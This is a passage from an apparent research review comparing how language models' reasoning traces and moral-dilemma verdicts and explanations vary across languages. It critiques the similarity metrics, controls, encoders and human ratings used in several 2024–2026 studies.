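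The weakest match usually came at the final step, even though both traces end with the same answer. The best match for English final steps averaged 0.504, compared with 0.546 for middle steps. The gap grew when both traces had the same number of steps, so an extra unmatched step at the end of one trace is unlikely to explain it. The final steps may instead make different points. In the earlier sandals question, the last English step repeats the dangers of frostbite and slipping, while the last Spanish step recommends closed, waterproof shoes. Step length also plays a part, since the gap was smaller among longer steps on two of the three benchmarks.

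### How much of the difference comes from the language

Two traces in the same language would also differ, so Sun and colleagues added a same-language control. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded about 100 English questions from each benchmark, changing as much of the wording as possible without changing the meaning. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 then answered the reworded questions. For each question, Sun and colleagues compared the original English trace with the trace for the reworded question and with the traces in other languages.

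*S* was on average 0.090 higher between the two English traces than between traces in different languages, and it was higher in 272 of 337 questions. The difference was in the same direction for both models on all three benchmarks and ranged from 0.041 to 0.136. Changing the language therefore lowers *S* more than rewording does.

But rewording seems to lower *S* more than changing the language does. Weighted by the number of questions, *S* averaged about 0.63 between two English traces and 0.54 across languages. If a direct translation scores about 0.83, as in the laptop example, then rewording lowers *S* by 0.20 and the change of language lowers it by a further 0.09. The comparison is rough because it rests on one translated trace, and with a lighter paraphrase, language would probably have accounted for more of the fall.

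The control also doesn't measure how much a model's output varies when an identical prompt is resampled. Sun and colleagues ran every model with random sampling turned off, and they list the lack of resampling among the study's limits. Piratla and colleagues found with factual questions that an answer that looks fixed with sampling off may be only one of several the model would give. Some of the difference between an English and a Hindi trace could come from this random variation, as could some of the difference between two English traces.

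Calibration may also account for part of the 0.090 difference, because it compares levels across language pairs that are calibrated differently. Sun and colleagues estimated that calibration alone could favour the English pair by up to 0.024. After they subtracted each combination's own estimate, differences of 0.046 to 0.124 remained. They made the estimates only at a raw cosine of 0.60, so the distortion could be larger elsewhere on the scale.

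*H* and *S* also disagreed within English. Among pairs of traces with high *H*, 41.2% to 60.0% of those within English fell outside the top quarter for *S*, compared with 50.5% to 64.6% of those across languages in the same run. Sun and colleagues accept that this disagreement is a property of the scores and not of multilingual models. Their warning about whole-text similarity therefore applies to any comparison of two explanations, but the lower *S* is specific to comparisons across languages.

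### Whether the scores measure reasoning

*S* was computed with LaBSE and *H* with BGE-M3, so the mismatch between them might only reflect a disagreement between the two encoders. To test this, Sun and colleagues recomputed *S* with BGE-M3. On the three benchmarks, 50.1% to 60.9% of Claude Opus 4.6's pairs with high *H* still fell outside the top quarter for *S*. With MiniLM, a third and much smaller encoder, the range was 57.9% to 62.1%. The mismatch doesn't depend on the original choice of encoders, at least for this model.

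The levels do depend on the encoder. The average gap between *H* and *S* was 0.207 with LaBSE, 0.225 with BGE-M3 and 0.125 with MiniLM. *H* stayed the same throughout, so switching from LaBSE to MiniLM raised *S* by about 0.08, nearly as much as the 0.090 effect of changing language in the English control. Sun and colleagues respond that readers should compare ranks under one encoder, not absolute scores. That is sensible, but the English control itself compares levels. They ran it on different models from the encoder test, so it is unclear how much the 0.090 would change with another encoder.

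Encoders of this kind also handle negation badly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity despite their opposite meanings. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gave a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of the sentences gave an even higher 0.98. These examples use other encoders, but if LaBSE has the same weakness, *S* could be high for two steps that contradict each other. Sun and colleagues' laptop tests didn't include a negated step.

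As a more direct check, bilingual volunteers compared 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs of traces by Claude Opus 4.6 without seeing any of the scores, and marked the reasoning in each pair as the same, partially different or substantially different. Their similarity ratings rose with *S* (rank correlations of 0.37 for Chinese and 0.44 for Spanish) and with *τ* (0.42 and 0.38), but had no clear relation to *H* (−0.07 and 0.03). For English–Chinese pairs with low *S*, raters cited missing content about four times as often as wording, so *S* doesn't just measure style.

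These correlations are modest, with *S* accounting for less than a fifth of the variation in the ratings. However, the raters disagreed with one another considerably, which limits how well any score could predict their ratings. GPT-5.6, given the same instructions as the first group of raters, matched their judgements less closely than *S* did and never chose "substantially different". The confidence intervals for *S* and GPT-5.6 overlap, so Sun and colleagues claim only that *S* predicts the ratings at least as well as GPT-5.6.

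Sun and colleagues gave both groups of volunteers the same 12 pairs of English traces to check that the groups applied the same standard. On a scale from 0 (substantially different) to 2 (the same), these pairs averaged 1.36 in one group and 1.31 in the other. The English–Chinese pairs averaged 1.29 and the English–Spanish pairs 1.28. These averages give little sign that readers see a large extra difference when the language changes, but 12 English pairs chosen for another purpose can't settle the question.

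### Differences that do no harm

Two correct proofs can differ without either being worse. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) distinguishes differences in approach from differences in wording, notation or layout. Two solutions take different approaches if they use different mathematical tools (algebra or geometry, say), set up the problem differently, or view it differently (with or without coordinates, for example).

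By this standard, the Hindi and Russian solutions to the compressed-gas problem take the same approach, and their *S* of 0.269 is low only because they split the work into steps at different points. Sun and colleagues found that differences in step count explain little of their overall results, since average *S* rose by no more than 0.023 when they kept only pairs with equal numbers of steps. But two traces with the same number of steps can still divide the work differently.

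Sun and colleagues mainly reply that a low score means divergence, not failure. They advise against using the scores to rank languages or train models. They also asked the bilingual raters whether each difference would change what a reviewer concluded from the trace, which is probably the best test of whether the difference matters. The paper includes no results for that question.

Scores were somewhat lower on harder questions. Among correct English–Chinese and English–Spanish pairs, *S* averaged 0.526 on questions that a model got right in only two of the seven languages and 0.579 on those it got right in all seven. Sun and colleagues also scored 225 pairs in which the model gave the same wrong answer in both languages. A randomly chosen correct pair had a higher *S* than a randomly chosen wrong pair about 65% of the time. Most of this difference disappeared when they compared questions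 of similar difficulty, and the rest could be due to chance.

This is still useful in practice, because a reviewer who sees the same answer in two languages has no other warning that it is wrong. Checking the quarter of agreeing pairs with the lowest *S* would catch 44.0% of the shared errors, compared with 28.9% with *H* and 25% at random. But only about 3.5% of the pairs in that quarter would be wrong, so the reviewer would be reading mostly correct answers.

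*What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) tested whether traces that differ from a model's English trace are worse, using four small open models on maths problems in ten languages. Traces that resembled the English trace, whether in the sequence of steps or in the whole text, were more often correct on average. That may be partly because the English traces were usually correct, and a model that misreads a question in Telugu will both depart from the English trace and get the answer wrong.

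Ki and colleagues then generated 32 traces per question and selected the one most like the English. On hard competition problems, this produced only small gains, which could have been due to chance. Selecting the trace with the largest share of steps that contributed directly to the answer worked better, with gains of up to 10%.

Reasoning habits that help in English may not help in other languages. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) reports that models set sub-goals, checked their work and backtracked more often when they reasoned in English, and were more accurate. But on the easier problems in Ki and colleagues' study, more self-checking was associated with correct answers in English and with wrong ones in Swahili and Telugu. A Swahili trace with fewer checks than its English counterpart is therefore not necessarily worse.

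None of these comparisons shows whether a difference in the reasons affected the answer. Testing that requires an intervention, such as swapping traces between languages (as Zhao and colleagues did) or damaging a trace to see whether the answer changes.

### Other ways to compare explanations

Some differences are clearly faults. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) checked whether reasoning traces support the answers they accompany. They collected about 65,000 traces from six models answering questions about history, government and general facts in six languages. They translated the non-English traces into English, removed the final answers and had one of the six models, Llama 4 Scout, identify which option the remaining text supported. The reasoning failed to support the model's own answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of English cases and 8.5% to 13.3% of Korean ones.

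This also happens when the answer is right. For Qwen2.5-32B, the published rates imply that about 9% of correct Korean answers came with reasoning that didn't support them, against 1.5% of correct English answers. Sun and colleagues' validity filter should remove many such traces, so their results probably understate how often correct answers come with bad reasoning.

Ovalle and colleagues connect the problem with non-Latin scripts, in which the rates were roughly two to three times as high. But script may not be the cause, because Ukrainian, written in Cyrillic, had rates close to those of Spanish for most models, while Korean had the highest rate for every model. The translation into English could also have damaged some traces. The judging model agreed with human raters on only 15 of 24 test items, which is a weak basis for measuring faults that occur in a few per cent of cases.

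Long answers to ordinary questions may diverge more than exam solutions do. In *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*, Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked four models, all now old, more than 400 health questions in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. GPT-4o divided each answer into parts and compared each part with the English version. Between 15% and 38% of the short summaries were inconsistent with the English, depending on the model and language. The range was 38% to 78% for guidelines and evidence, and 60% to 86% for individual caveats.

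So a patient who asked in Turkish would usually have got the same basic advice as one who asked in English, but often with different evidence and caveats. Many of these inconsistencies are omissions rather than contradictions. Turkish answers often left out the evidence or the caveats, and Schlicht and colleagues counted a missing part as inconsistent. They also didn't compare repeated answers in the same language, and two English answers to one health question might well include different caveats too.

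Graders can also score the quality of the reasons in each language instead of matching them. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) did this for diagnostic cases in English and French, using an 18-point scale that covered both the reasoning and the diagnosis. Four of the five models scored higher in English, by 0.37 to 0.91 points, and OpenAI's o3 showed no overall difference. These gaps are small, at 2% to 5% of the scale, but the reasons could differ more in content than in score, since two different lines of reasoning can earn the same mark.

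When a decision involves values, the content of the reasons matters more than their layout. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked models to advise a fictional nuclear power that was already beating a non-nuclear rival. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a strike in 30 runs in French or 30 in Japanese. It objected that a strike would be excessive in 80% of its French responses, while in half of its Japanese responses it objected to the harm to people, such as the sacrifice of millions of lives.

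The repeated runs make it unlikely that one odd response produced this contrast. But Touchent sorted the reasons with a separate keyword list for each language, and one list may cover more ways of expressing an idea than another. The contrast also depends on how narrow the categories are. When Touchent counted moral terms, human costs and disproportion together, 93% of the French responses and 80% of the Japanese ones contained such language.

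## Moral dilemmas: different verdicts and the reasons given for them

Moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer, so someone who asks a model about one has to judge the reply largely by its reasons. If the verdict changes with the language, the reasons should explain why. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared verdicts and reasons in six languages and found that the verdicts varied much more than the reasons. Li and colleagues, who reported the paternity case, separated the language of the story from the language of the reasoning. They concluded that models judge more leniently in Chinese but keep the same moral priorities. Both conclusions depend heavily on how the researchers measured the reasons.

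### Earlier tests

Most earlier multilingual studies recorded what models chose but not why. In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) gave several models 6,500 dilemmas about self-driving cars in ten languages and told them to reply only "1" or "2". The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment with millions of human participants. The models' preferences differed between languages and didn't match those of the languages' speakers. Llama 3 70B tended to save fewer people rather than more, and pets rather than people. Because the models gave no reasons, it is hard to tell whether Llama preferred these outcomes or misunderstood the task.

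Aksoy (2024) gave four models a questionnaire about moral values in eight languages, and their answers varied by language. Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, used the Defining Issues Test, in which people say which considerations matter most in a dilemma. Models did worse on it in Hindi and Swahili than in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese.

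Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Reasoning Across Languages*, translated moral questions into five languages. On the shortest questions, GPT-4 scored 96.5% in English and 86.7% in Vietnamese. Most of their statistical tests found no significant difference between languages, which they treat as evidence of inconsistency. That is backwards, because a non-significant result means only that the test found no clear difference.

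### Verdicts in six languages

Farid and colleagues tested 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Two of their four question sets were originally in English: MoralExceptQA, about when it is acceptable to break a rule, and ETHICS, which covers common sense, duty, justice, well-being and virtue. A third, CMoralEval, was originally in Chinese. The researchers machine-translated these three sets into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, has separate human judgements from speakers of each language.

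The scores are weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and here measures how well a model's verdicts match the human ones. Random guessing between two equally common answers scores about 0.5. On the English sets, models did best in English. On the Chinese set, even the best languages averaged only about 0.5, so that set gives little evidence about which language models do best in.

The gap was widest on UniMoral. Average scores were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The right answer in each language is whatever most participants who speak it chose, so a model that adapted to each community would do well in all six. Farid and colleagues conclude that models don't adapt, and that translation can't explain the gap because UniMoral is native to each language.

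In *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, Kumar and Jurgens (2025), who are also among Farid's co-authors, describe how they built UniMoral. A language model wrote or rephrased the dilemmas in English, a translation system put them into the other five languages, and people checked the results. Because the judgements are native, UniMoral removes the advantage English gets when English speakers' answers are used for every language, but its dilemmas are still translated.

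The Hindi score needs another explanation, because 0.32 is worse than guessing. Eleven of the 13 models scored 0.35 or less, and a model that always chose the same option would score about 0.33 if the two answers were equally common. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model overall, scored 0.90 on UniMoral in both English and Arabic but 0.34 in Hindi. Yet in Hindi it scored 0.89 on the common-sense part of ETHICS and 0.93 on the justice part, so it can follow moral questions in that language. A fault in the prompt, the answer format or the scoring seems more likely than a failure of moral understanding. In one example that Farid and colleagues publish, the Hindi reply contained no usable verdict.

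Comparing verdicts directly shows smaller differences. On the English-origin questions, models gave different verdicts in English and Spanish 18% of the time, in English and Russian 20%, and in English and Chinese 21%. On UniMoral, verdicts differed between English, Spanish and Russian only 9% to 13% of the time. The English and Russian scores on UniMoral are 0.18 apart, which is more than the share of verdicts that differ, so part of that gap probably comes from differences between the human answers.

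Farid and colleagues ran no same-language control. Judging by the controls that Yin and Han and Kim ran on other tasks, ordinary variation could account for a good part of the 9% to 21%.

In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) object that translated dilemmas stay tied to American culture. They had a model adapt each dilemma to the new setting and native speakers revise it. For example, the Korean version replaces Amazon with a Korean company, Naver or Kakao. Adapted dilemmas are a fairer test of whether a model can advise Korean speakers, but they are less useful for measuring consistency because the two versions no longer describe the same case.

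### The moral theories in the explanations

Farid and colleagues then had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, score how strongly each of Qwen3.5-27B's explanations drew on ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's well-being, had the largest share in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, at 0.38 to 0.56. In Hindi, deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, had the largest share, at 0.38. The explanations also went through similar stages in every language, usually identifying the problem and then applying an ethical principle.

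The claim that reasons converge while verdicts diverge relies on this evidence, which comes from one model, whereas the verdicts come from 13. One expert checked Llama's scores for 20 explanations in English and 20 in Hindi. The average error was 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi, so the scores were less accurate in Hindi, the one language that stood out. Nobody checked the scores in the other four languages.

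Some of the convergence also comes from the instructions. The prompts for several parts of ETHICS tell the model which theory to use. For example, the Hindi prompt for the questions on well-being describes the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics and asks which action would produce the most well-being overall. If the model gets the same instruction in six languages, similar theories in its explanations mainly show that it followed the instruction. Larger question sets also count for more in the shares.

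Ten broad labels can also hide large differences. Farid and colleagues show one model's answers to whether someone has a reasonable explanation for no longer exercising if their trainer is taking a break after overworking. In English, the model said yes, because the trainer's overwork is a fair and relevant factor. In Russian, it also said yes, but for a different reason, that such breaks may indicate the trainer is inefficient. In Arabic, it said no, because the trainer can no longer train effectively, which is nearly the same premise that supported a yes in Russian.

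A model can also name a theory without using it. Lee and colleagues had a model first choose the moral theories and principles relevant to a case and then reason with them. One case concerned a fire chief who thought he could take wood from trees his crew had felled. The model had to judge whether punishing him was acceptable to a character who values both public ethics and forgiveness. It chose ten principles but explicitly mentioned only two in its reasoning, both about upholding official duties. It judged the punishment acceptable, although the case was labeled ambiguous in the answer key.

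Farid and colleagues also looked for the sources of the explanations in the training data of OLMo 2, a model whose training text is public. Only about 3% of the words in its English responses matched that text verbatim, and the figure was similarly low in other languages. The matching pages were mostly in the language of the response. They conclude that similar moral reasoning can emerge from different training texts. The low overlap suggests that the model wasn't copying whole arguments. But Chinese words can hardly match an English page, so this method would miss any reasoning the model learned in English and expressed in Chinese.

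### Separating the story from the reasoning

Farid and colleagues changed the language of the question and the reasoning together. Li and colleagues varied them separately, using English and Chinese. They used 847 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong, and 1,048 dilemmas from CMoralEval rewritten in the same style. Language models translated each set into the other language. Nine models then judged every story in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language.

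Let *Y*(story, reasoning) be the percentage of stories in which a model condemns the narrator. Li and colleagues measure the effect of each language by changing it while holding the other fixed, and then averaging the sizes of the two changes:

reasoning effect = ½ × ( |*Y*(EN, CN) − *Y*(EN, EN)| + |*Y*(CN, CN) − *Y*(CN, EN)| )

input effect = ½ × ( |*Y*(CN, EN) − *Y*(EN, EN)| + |*Y*(CN, CN) − *Y*(EN, CN)| )

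Suppose that a model condemns the narrator at these rates:

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **English story** | 50% | 42% |
| **Chinese story** | 48% | 41% |

Switching the reasoning to Chinese lowers the rate by 8 points for English stories and 7 for Chinese ones, so the average reasoning effect is 7.5 points. Switching the story to Chinese lowers the rate by 2 points with English reasoning and 1 with Chinese reasoning, so the average input effect is 1.5 points.

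The reasoning effect averaged 7.16 points on the Reddit posts, and the input effect averaged 3.46. On the Chinese dilemmas, the averages were 6.88 and 3.34. Li and colleagues conclude that the language of the written reasoning matters about twice as much as the language of the story.

The factor of two is less certain than the direction of the difference. Li and colleagues also publish each model's rates, and applying the same formulas to those rates gives 11.3 and 7.2 points for the Reddit posts and 6.2 and 2.0 for the Chinese dilemmas. At least one of the published figures is probably wrong. Grok-4's rate for English stories rises by 19.2 points with Chinese reasoning, but in another table, only 12.0% of its verdicts change with the reasoning language. A rate can't normally move by more than the share of verdicts that change. The reasoning effect is larger in both versions, but the ratio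 ranges from about 1.6 to 3.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Reddit posts with Google Translate instead of a language model as the translator. The reasoning effect averaged 7.79 points and the input effect 3.35, so the original translator is unlikely to have produced the pattern. But the results varied widely between models. For five of the eight, the two effects were within about a point of each other. Most of the difference between the averages came from DeepSeek-R1, Nemotron-Nano and above all Ernie-4.5, whose reasoning effect was nearly 28 points.

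The choice of translator may matter more for the overall shift towards leniency. When the story and the reasoning both changed to Chinese, models condemned the narrator 5.6 points less often with the original translations and 2.6 points less often with Google's. This difference could be due to chance, but the looser, more colloquial original translations may have made some narrators seem more sympathetic.

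### Why equal numbers of flips give unequal shifts

Li and colleagues also counted how many individual verdicts changed. By that measure, the language of the reasoning doesn't matter more than the language of the story. These are the averages over the nine models:

| | Reddit posts | Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| **Shift in the rate of condemnation** | | |
| Story language changes | 3.46 points | 3.34 points |
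| Reasoning language changes | 7.16 points | 6.88 points |
| **Verdicts that flip** | | |
| Story language changes | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Reasoning language changes | 17.8% | 13.1% |

On the Reddit posts, every model had roughly equal numbers of the two kinds of flip. The same was true of five models on the Chinese dilemmas, but the other four (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-OSS-20B, Grok-4 and GLM-4.6) flipped clearly more often when the story changed.

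Both sets of figures can be right because flips in opposite directions cancel in an average. If changing the story flips 18 verdicts in 100, 10 towards condemnation and 8 towards leniency, the rate moves by 2 points. If changing the reasoning also flips 18, but 5 towards condemnation and 13 towards leniency, the rate moves by 8 points.

When verdicts flipped between reasoning languages, they more often went from condemning the narrator to excusing them than the reverse. Across 13,017 pairs of judgements on the Reddit posts, with the same story in the same language but different reasoning languages, 19.34% of verdicts flipped. In 13.1% of all pairs the verdict went from condemning to excusing, and in 6.2% it went the other way, a net shift of 6.9 points.

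Changing the language of the story is about as likely to change the verdict as changing the language of the reasoning. The reasoning language has a more predictable effect, with verdicts usually more lenient when the reasoning is in Chinese.

The net shift is also better evidence of a language effect than the number of flips. Li and colleagues didn't test paraphrases or repeated prompts in one language, so ordinary variation could account for many of the flips. But random flips would mostly cancel out: if 18% of verdicts on 847 stories flipped at random, the rate would typically move by about 1.2 points. A shift of that size could explain a third of the input effect but little of the reasoning effect.

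Many of the stories whose verdicts flip may be close calls. Li and colleagues estimate that about half of the unstable Reddit stories flip when either language changes alone, as one would expect if any small change could alter the verdict in a borderline case. They inferred this share from average flip rates and didn't track each story. A paraphrase in English might change the verdict on many of the same stories.

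### What else changed with the reasoning language

To get Chinese reasoning, Li and colleagues told each model that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese. In the same instruction, they told it to write all its output in Chinese. The instruction therefore changed the model's persona, its reasoning language and the language of its final explanation at once.

The models nearly always reasoned in Chinese about English stories when instructed to, but some kept using Chinese when instructed to reason in English about Chinese stories. For the six models that complied more than 90% of the time, the reasoning effect was 5.17 points and the input effect was 3.54. For the other three, the figures were 10.71 and 3.13. The reasoning effect is therefore twice the input effect overall in large part because of the models that followed the instruction least.

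Ernie-4.5 never followed the English instruction on the Chinese dilemmas, but it condemned the narrator 43.6% of the time under that instruction and 31.5% under the Chinese one. If its traces were in Chinese both times, the language of the trace can't explain this 12-point gap, though the persona or the wording of the instruction could.

Li and colleagues tested the persona explanation by telling three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would use in English. The share of verdicts that flipped relative to English fell from 50.0% to 36.7% for Ernie, from 28.6% to 25.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 11.5% to 7.7% for Claude. The test used only 30 stories, so these falls amount to about four stories for Ernie and one each for the others. The remaining flips suggest that the instruction doesn't remove the effect, but the falls are too small to show how much it helps.

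Chinese reasoning traces also had about a quarter as many characters as English ones. Much of this difference is due to script, since Chinese needs far fewer characters to express the same content, but the models may also have reasoned more briefly. Shorter rationales tended to come with lenient verdicts, so models may be more lenient in Chinese because they reason less, not because the language evokes different norms. Li and colleagues suggest comparing traces of similar length, or asking for a verdict without reasoning, but did neither.

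### Severity or priorities

Li and colleagues argue that changing the language alters how harshly models judge but not which values they prioritize. If they are right, an explanation in Chinese that appeals to a different value would be misleading about why the verdict changed.

They didn't get the priorities from the stated reasons. Five language models scored each story from −2 to +2 on six values: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. Li and colleagues then split authority into family and society, which made seven. For each model and each combination of languages, they fitted the equation

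log( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = β₀ + β₁ × score₁ + … + β₇ × score₇

where *P* is the probability that the model condemns the narrator. The constant β₀ represents general severity, and each of the other coefficients shows how strongly one value in the story predicts the verdict.

The estimated probability that Ernie condemns someone in a Reddit post that scores zero on every value was 55% when the story and reasoning were in English and 28% when they were in Chinese (β₀ fell from 0.218 to −0.939). The coefficient for care barely changed, from −0.759 to −0.801. Across models, the order of the seven coefficients was similar between languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88.

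Even with a correlation of 0.88, the order of the values can change. If three pairs of neighbours among the seven values swapped places, six values would move by one rank and the correlation would still be 0.89. The equation predicts verdicts only moderately well. Given one story that a model condemned and one that it excused, the equation ranks them correctly about 77% of the time. It describes a model's average tendencies and can't show which value determined the verdict in a particular case.

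The models' scores for some values also agree poorly with human ratings. Two of the researchers scored 40 difficult cases by hand, and the rank correlation between their ratings and the models' was 0.65 for care but 0.28 for loyalty and −0.27 for equality. Loyalty and equality are the two values that supposedly changed places in the paternity case.

Farid and colleagues found a similar match between English and Chinese, but not in every language. They used a dictionary of morally charged words to measure the values in each question. In English, Chinese and Russian, words about care and fairness were associated with a verdict of "permissible", and words about loyalty, authority and sanctity with the opposite verdict. In Hindi, however, words about loyalty strongly predicted "permissible", and in Spanish, words about fairness predicted the opposite verdict. Some of these differences may come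 from the dictionary, which they had to translate from English. Even so, a result for English and Chinese doesn't necessarily hold for other languages.

Li and colleagues' examples also seem to contradict their claim about priorities. In one, a couple who have lost their home to their child's medical debts are staying with the wife's sister, who asks them to stop showering together. When the story and reasoning were in English, the model's verdict was against the sister, and the stated reason was that she had imposed a needless restriction on guests under extreme stress. When both were in Chinese, the verdict was in her favor, and the stated reasons were that homeowners may set basic rules and that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture.

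In another dilemma, the administrator of a discussion site deletes every controversial thread about a public figure. In English, the model called this censorship. In Chinese, it excused the administrator, who meant to keep order, and added that social media management in China emphasizes a clean cyberspace.

Li and colleagues say that in these examples the reasoning language activates different moral frameworks, but elsewhere in the paper they say that models don't adopt a different framework in Chinese. The examples can't establish the first claim, because Li and colleagues chose ones where the verdict had flipped and the values had shifted a lot. The story's language also changed along with the reasoning language, so it could be responsible for the differences. But the average coefficients can't rule the claim out, because a change of priorities in a few hundred stories might barely affect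 an average over many stories where the priorities stayed the same.

As in the paternity case, the stated reasons could be rationalisations. The model may excuse the sister because it is more lenient in Chinese, and then cite Chinese family culture to justify the verdict. Li and colleagues didn't alter the stories to test this, for example by making the sister another guest instead of the homeowner.

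### When the reasons are alike

Li and colleagues tested whether similar reasons go with similar verdicts. They used sentence embeddings to measure how similar the English and Chinese texts were in each of the 13,017 pairs. The verdicts differed in 19.34% of all pairs, but in only 2.93% (32 of 1,092) of the pairs whose traces and explanations were both in the most similar quarter.

They conclude that the content of the reasoning explains part of the effect. They suggest that the remaining flips may arise when the model turns its reasoning into a verdict.

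Most of the fall, however, comes from the explanations. When only the traces were in the most similar quarter, 14.47% of verdicts still flipped. Models gave their verdict before explaining it, and an explanation for condemning someone will naturally differ from one for excusing them. Similar explanations are therefore partly a consequence of matching verdicts and can't show what caused them.

The traces are more informative because they come before the verdict. Even among the most similar pairs of traces, about one in seven led to opposite verdicts. Perhaps the verdict didn't depend much on the trace, but whole-text similarity is also a crude measure, as Sun and colleagues found with exam questions. Two traces that discuss the same family, debts and bathroom will score as similar even if they differ in the one sentence that decides the case.

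### The comparison with bilingual people

People can also judge dilemmas differently in a foreign language. They tend to make more utilitarian choices than in their native language, according to the research summarized in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2024). For example, they are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The usual explanation is that a foreign language creates emotional distance. The effect weakens as people become more proficient and depends on the type of dilemma.

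Li and colleagues see an imperfect parallel with their own results. They suggest that models may pick up different moral associations from texts in different languages. If so, the change in verdicts might be a human-like trait rather than a fault in training, but users would still get different verdicts without knowing it.

The parallel is weak. A more utilitarian choice isn't the same as a more lenient verdict, and excusing someone who quarrelled with a relative needn't involve any trade-off between lives. It is also unclear which language would be foreign to a model. Ernie, made by the Chinese company Baidu, became far more lenient in Chinese than in English, though Chinese might seem the closest thing it has to a native language. And if models resembled bilingual people, they should use more utilitarian reasoning in the languages they know least well. But in Farid and colleagues' results,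 Hindi had the lowest scores on UniMoral and was the only language in which utilitarian reasoning didn't come first.

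## What changes when the model reasons in another language

Some of the models in Li and colleagues' study kept reasoning in Chinese after being told to use English. Most reasoning models have a usual reasoning language, and instructions often don't change it. When researchers do change it, accuracy often falls, and the new trace may differ in its reasoning as well as its language.

### The default language

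In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) gave 5,156 Greek questions to two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Neither wrote a reasoning trace that was at least 90% Greek. In a sample of 1,000 traces, about a third of the letters in a typical trace were Greek, and only 4.2% of traces were purely English. Qwen3.6 switched language 16.4 times per 100 sentences and GPT-OSS 9.7 times, so it is hard to say that such a trace has one reasoning language.

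Models can also default to Chinese. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. When they gave it competition maths problems in French and told it to think in French, about 97% of its traces were in English. When the problems were in Japanese and it was told to think in Japanese, 80% were in Chinese and 9% in Japanese. Qi and colleagues point to the training data, in which English and Chinese are the most common languages. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model nearly always used Russian when told to think in Russian.

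Models seem to revert to their default language when problems are harder. Qi and colleagues' model used the requested language 94% of the time on school maths but only 46% on competition maths. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, found a similar pattern in a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. When not told which language to use, it reasoned in the question's language for 31% of non-English school maths problems and 0.2% of more advanced ones.

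### Setting the language and checking it

The simplest way to set the reasoning language is to include an instruction in the prompt, such as "Please always think in German", written in German. Alternatively, the researcher can write the first words of the reasoning trace, such as "By request, I will begin to think in German", also in German, and let the model continue. A language model predicts each word from the text so far, so a German opening makes a German continuation more likely.

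Giving a model an opening phrase for its reasoning works far better than instructing it to reason in another language. Zhao and colleagues tested eight models on translated exam questions. When instructed to reason in Bengali or Yoruba, no model wrote more than 20% of its reasoning in the requested language, but with an opening phrase, every model wrote at least 73% of it in that language.

This gap persists in newer open models. An instruction raised Qwen3.5-4B's rate on school maths only from 31.0% to 33.9%, while an opening phrase raised it to 94.3%. Mofakhami and colleagues report that even much stronger models, such as Command A+ and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, don't always reason in the user's language. They also point out that people who use a model through a company's platform can't write the start of its trace, so only the provider can add an opening phrase. Instructions worked better in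 Li and colleagues' study, which included closed models, but the requested language was Chinese and the task was a short moral judgement.

Compliance rates also depend on how researchers measure compliance. Zhao and colleagues split each trace into sentences and report the share in the requested language. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, remove formulas and code, cut the rest into 128-character pieces and require at least 90% of the pieces to be in the right language. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, counts a trace as Japanese if it contains at least one character of hiragana, one of the Japanese scripts. A trace that is half English and half Japanese would score 50% by the first method, fail by the second and pass by the third.

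*Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measures accuracy, the language of the reasoning trace and the language of the final answer separately, because the answer's language needs its own check.

### The cost in accuracy

These are Qi and colleagues' results for the 32-billion-parameter model, averaged over 11 languages:

| | Traces in the requested language | Correct answers |
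|---|---|---|
| **School maths** | | |
| Instruction | 94.0% | 70.2% |
| Opening phrase | 98.8% | 71.7% |
| **Graduate-level science** | | |
| Instruction | 42.3% | 40.3% |
| Opening phrase | 96.6% | 33.4% |
| **Competition maths** | | |
| Instruction | 46.3% | 25.5% |
| Opening phrase | 97.9% | 17.0% |

Accuracy fell where the opening phrase changed the reasoning language most. On school maths, where the model already complied, there was no loss.

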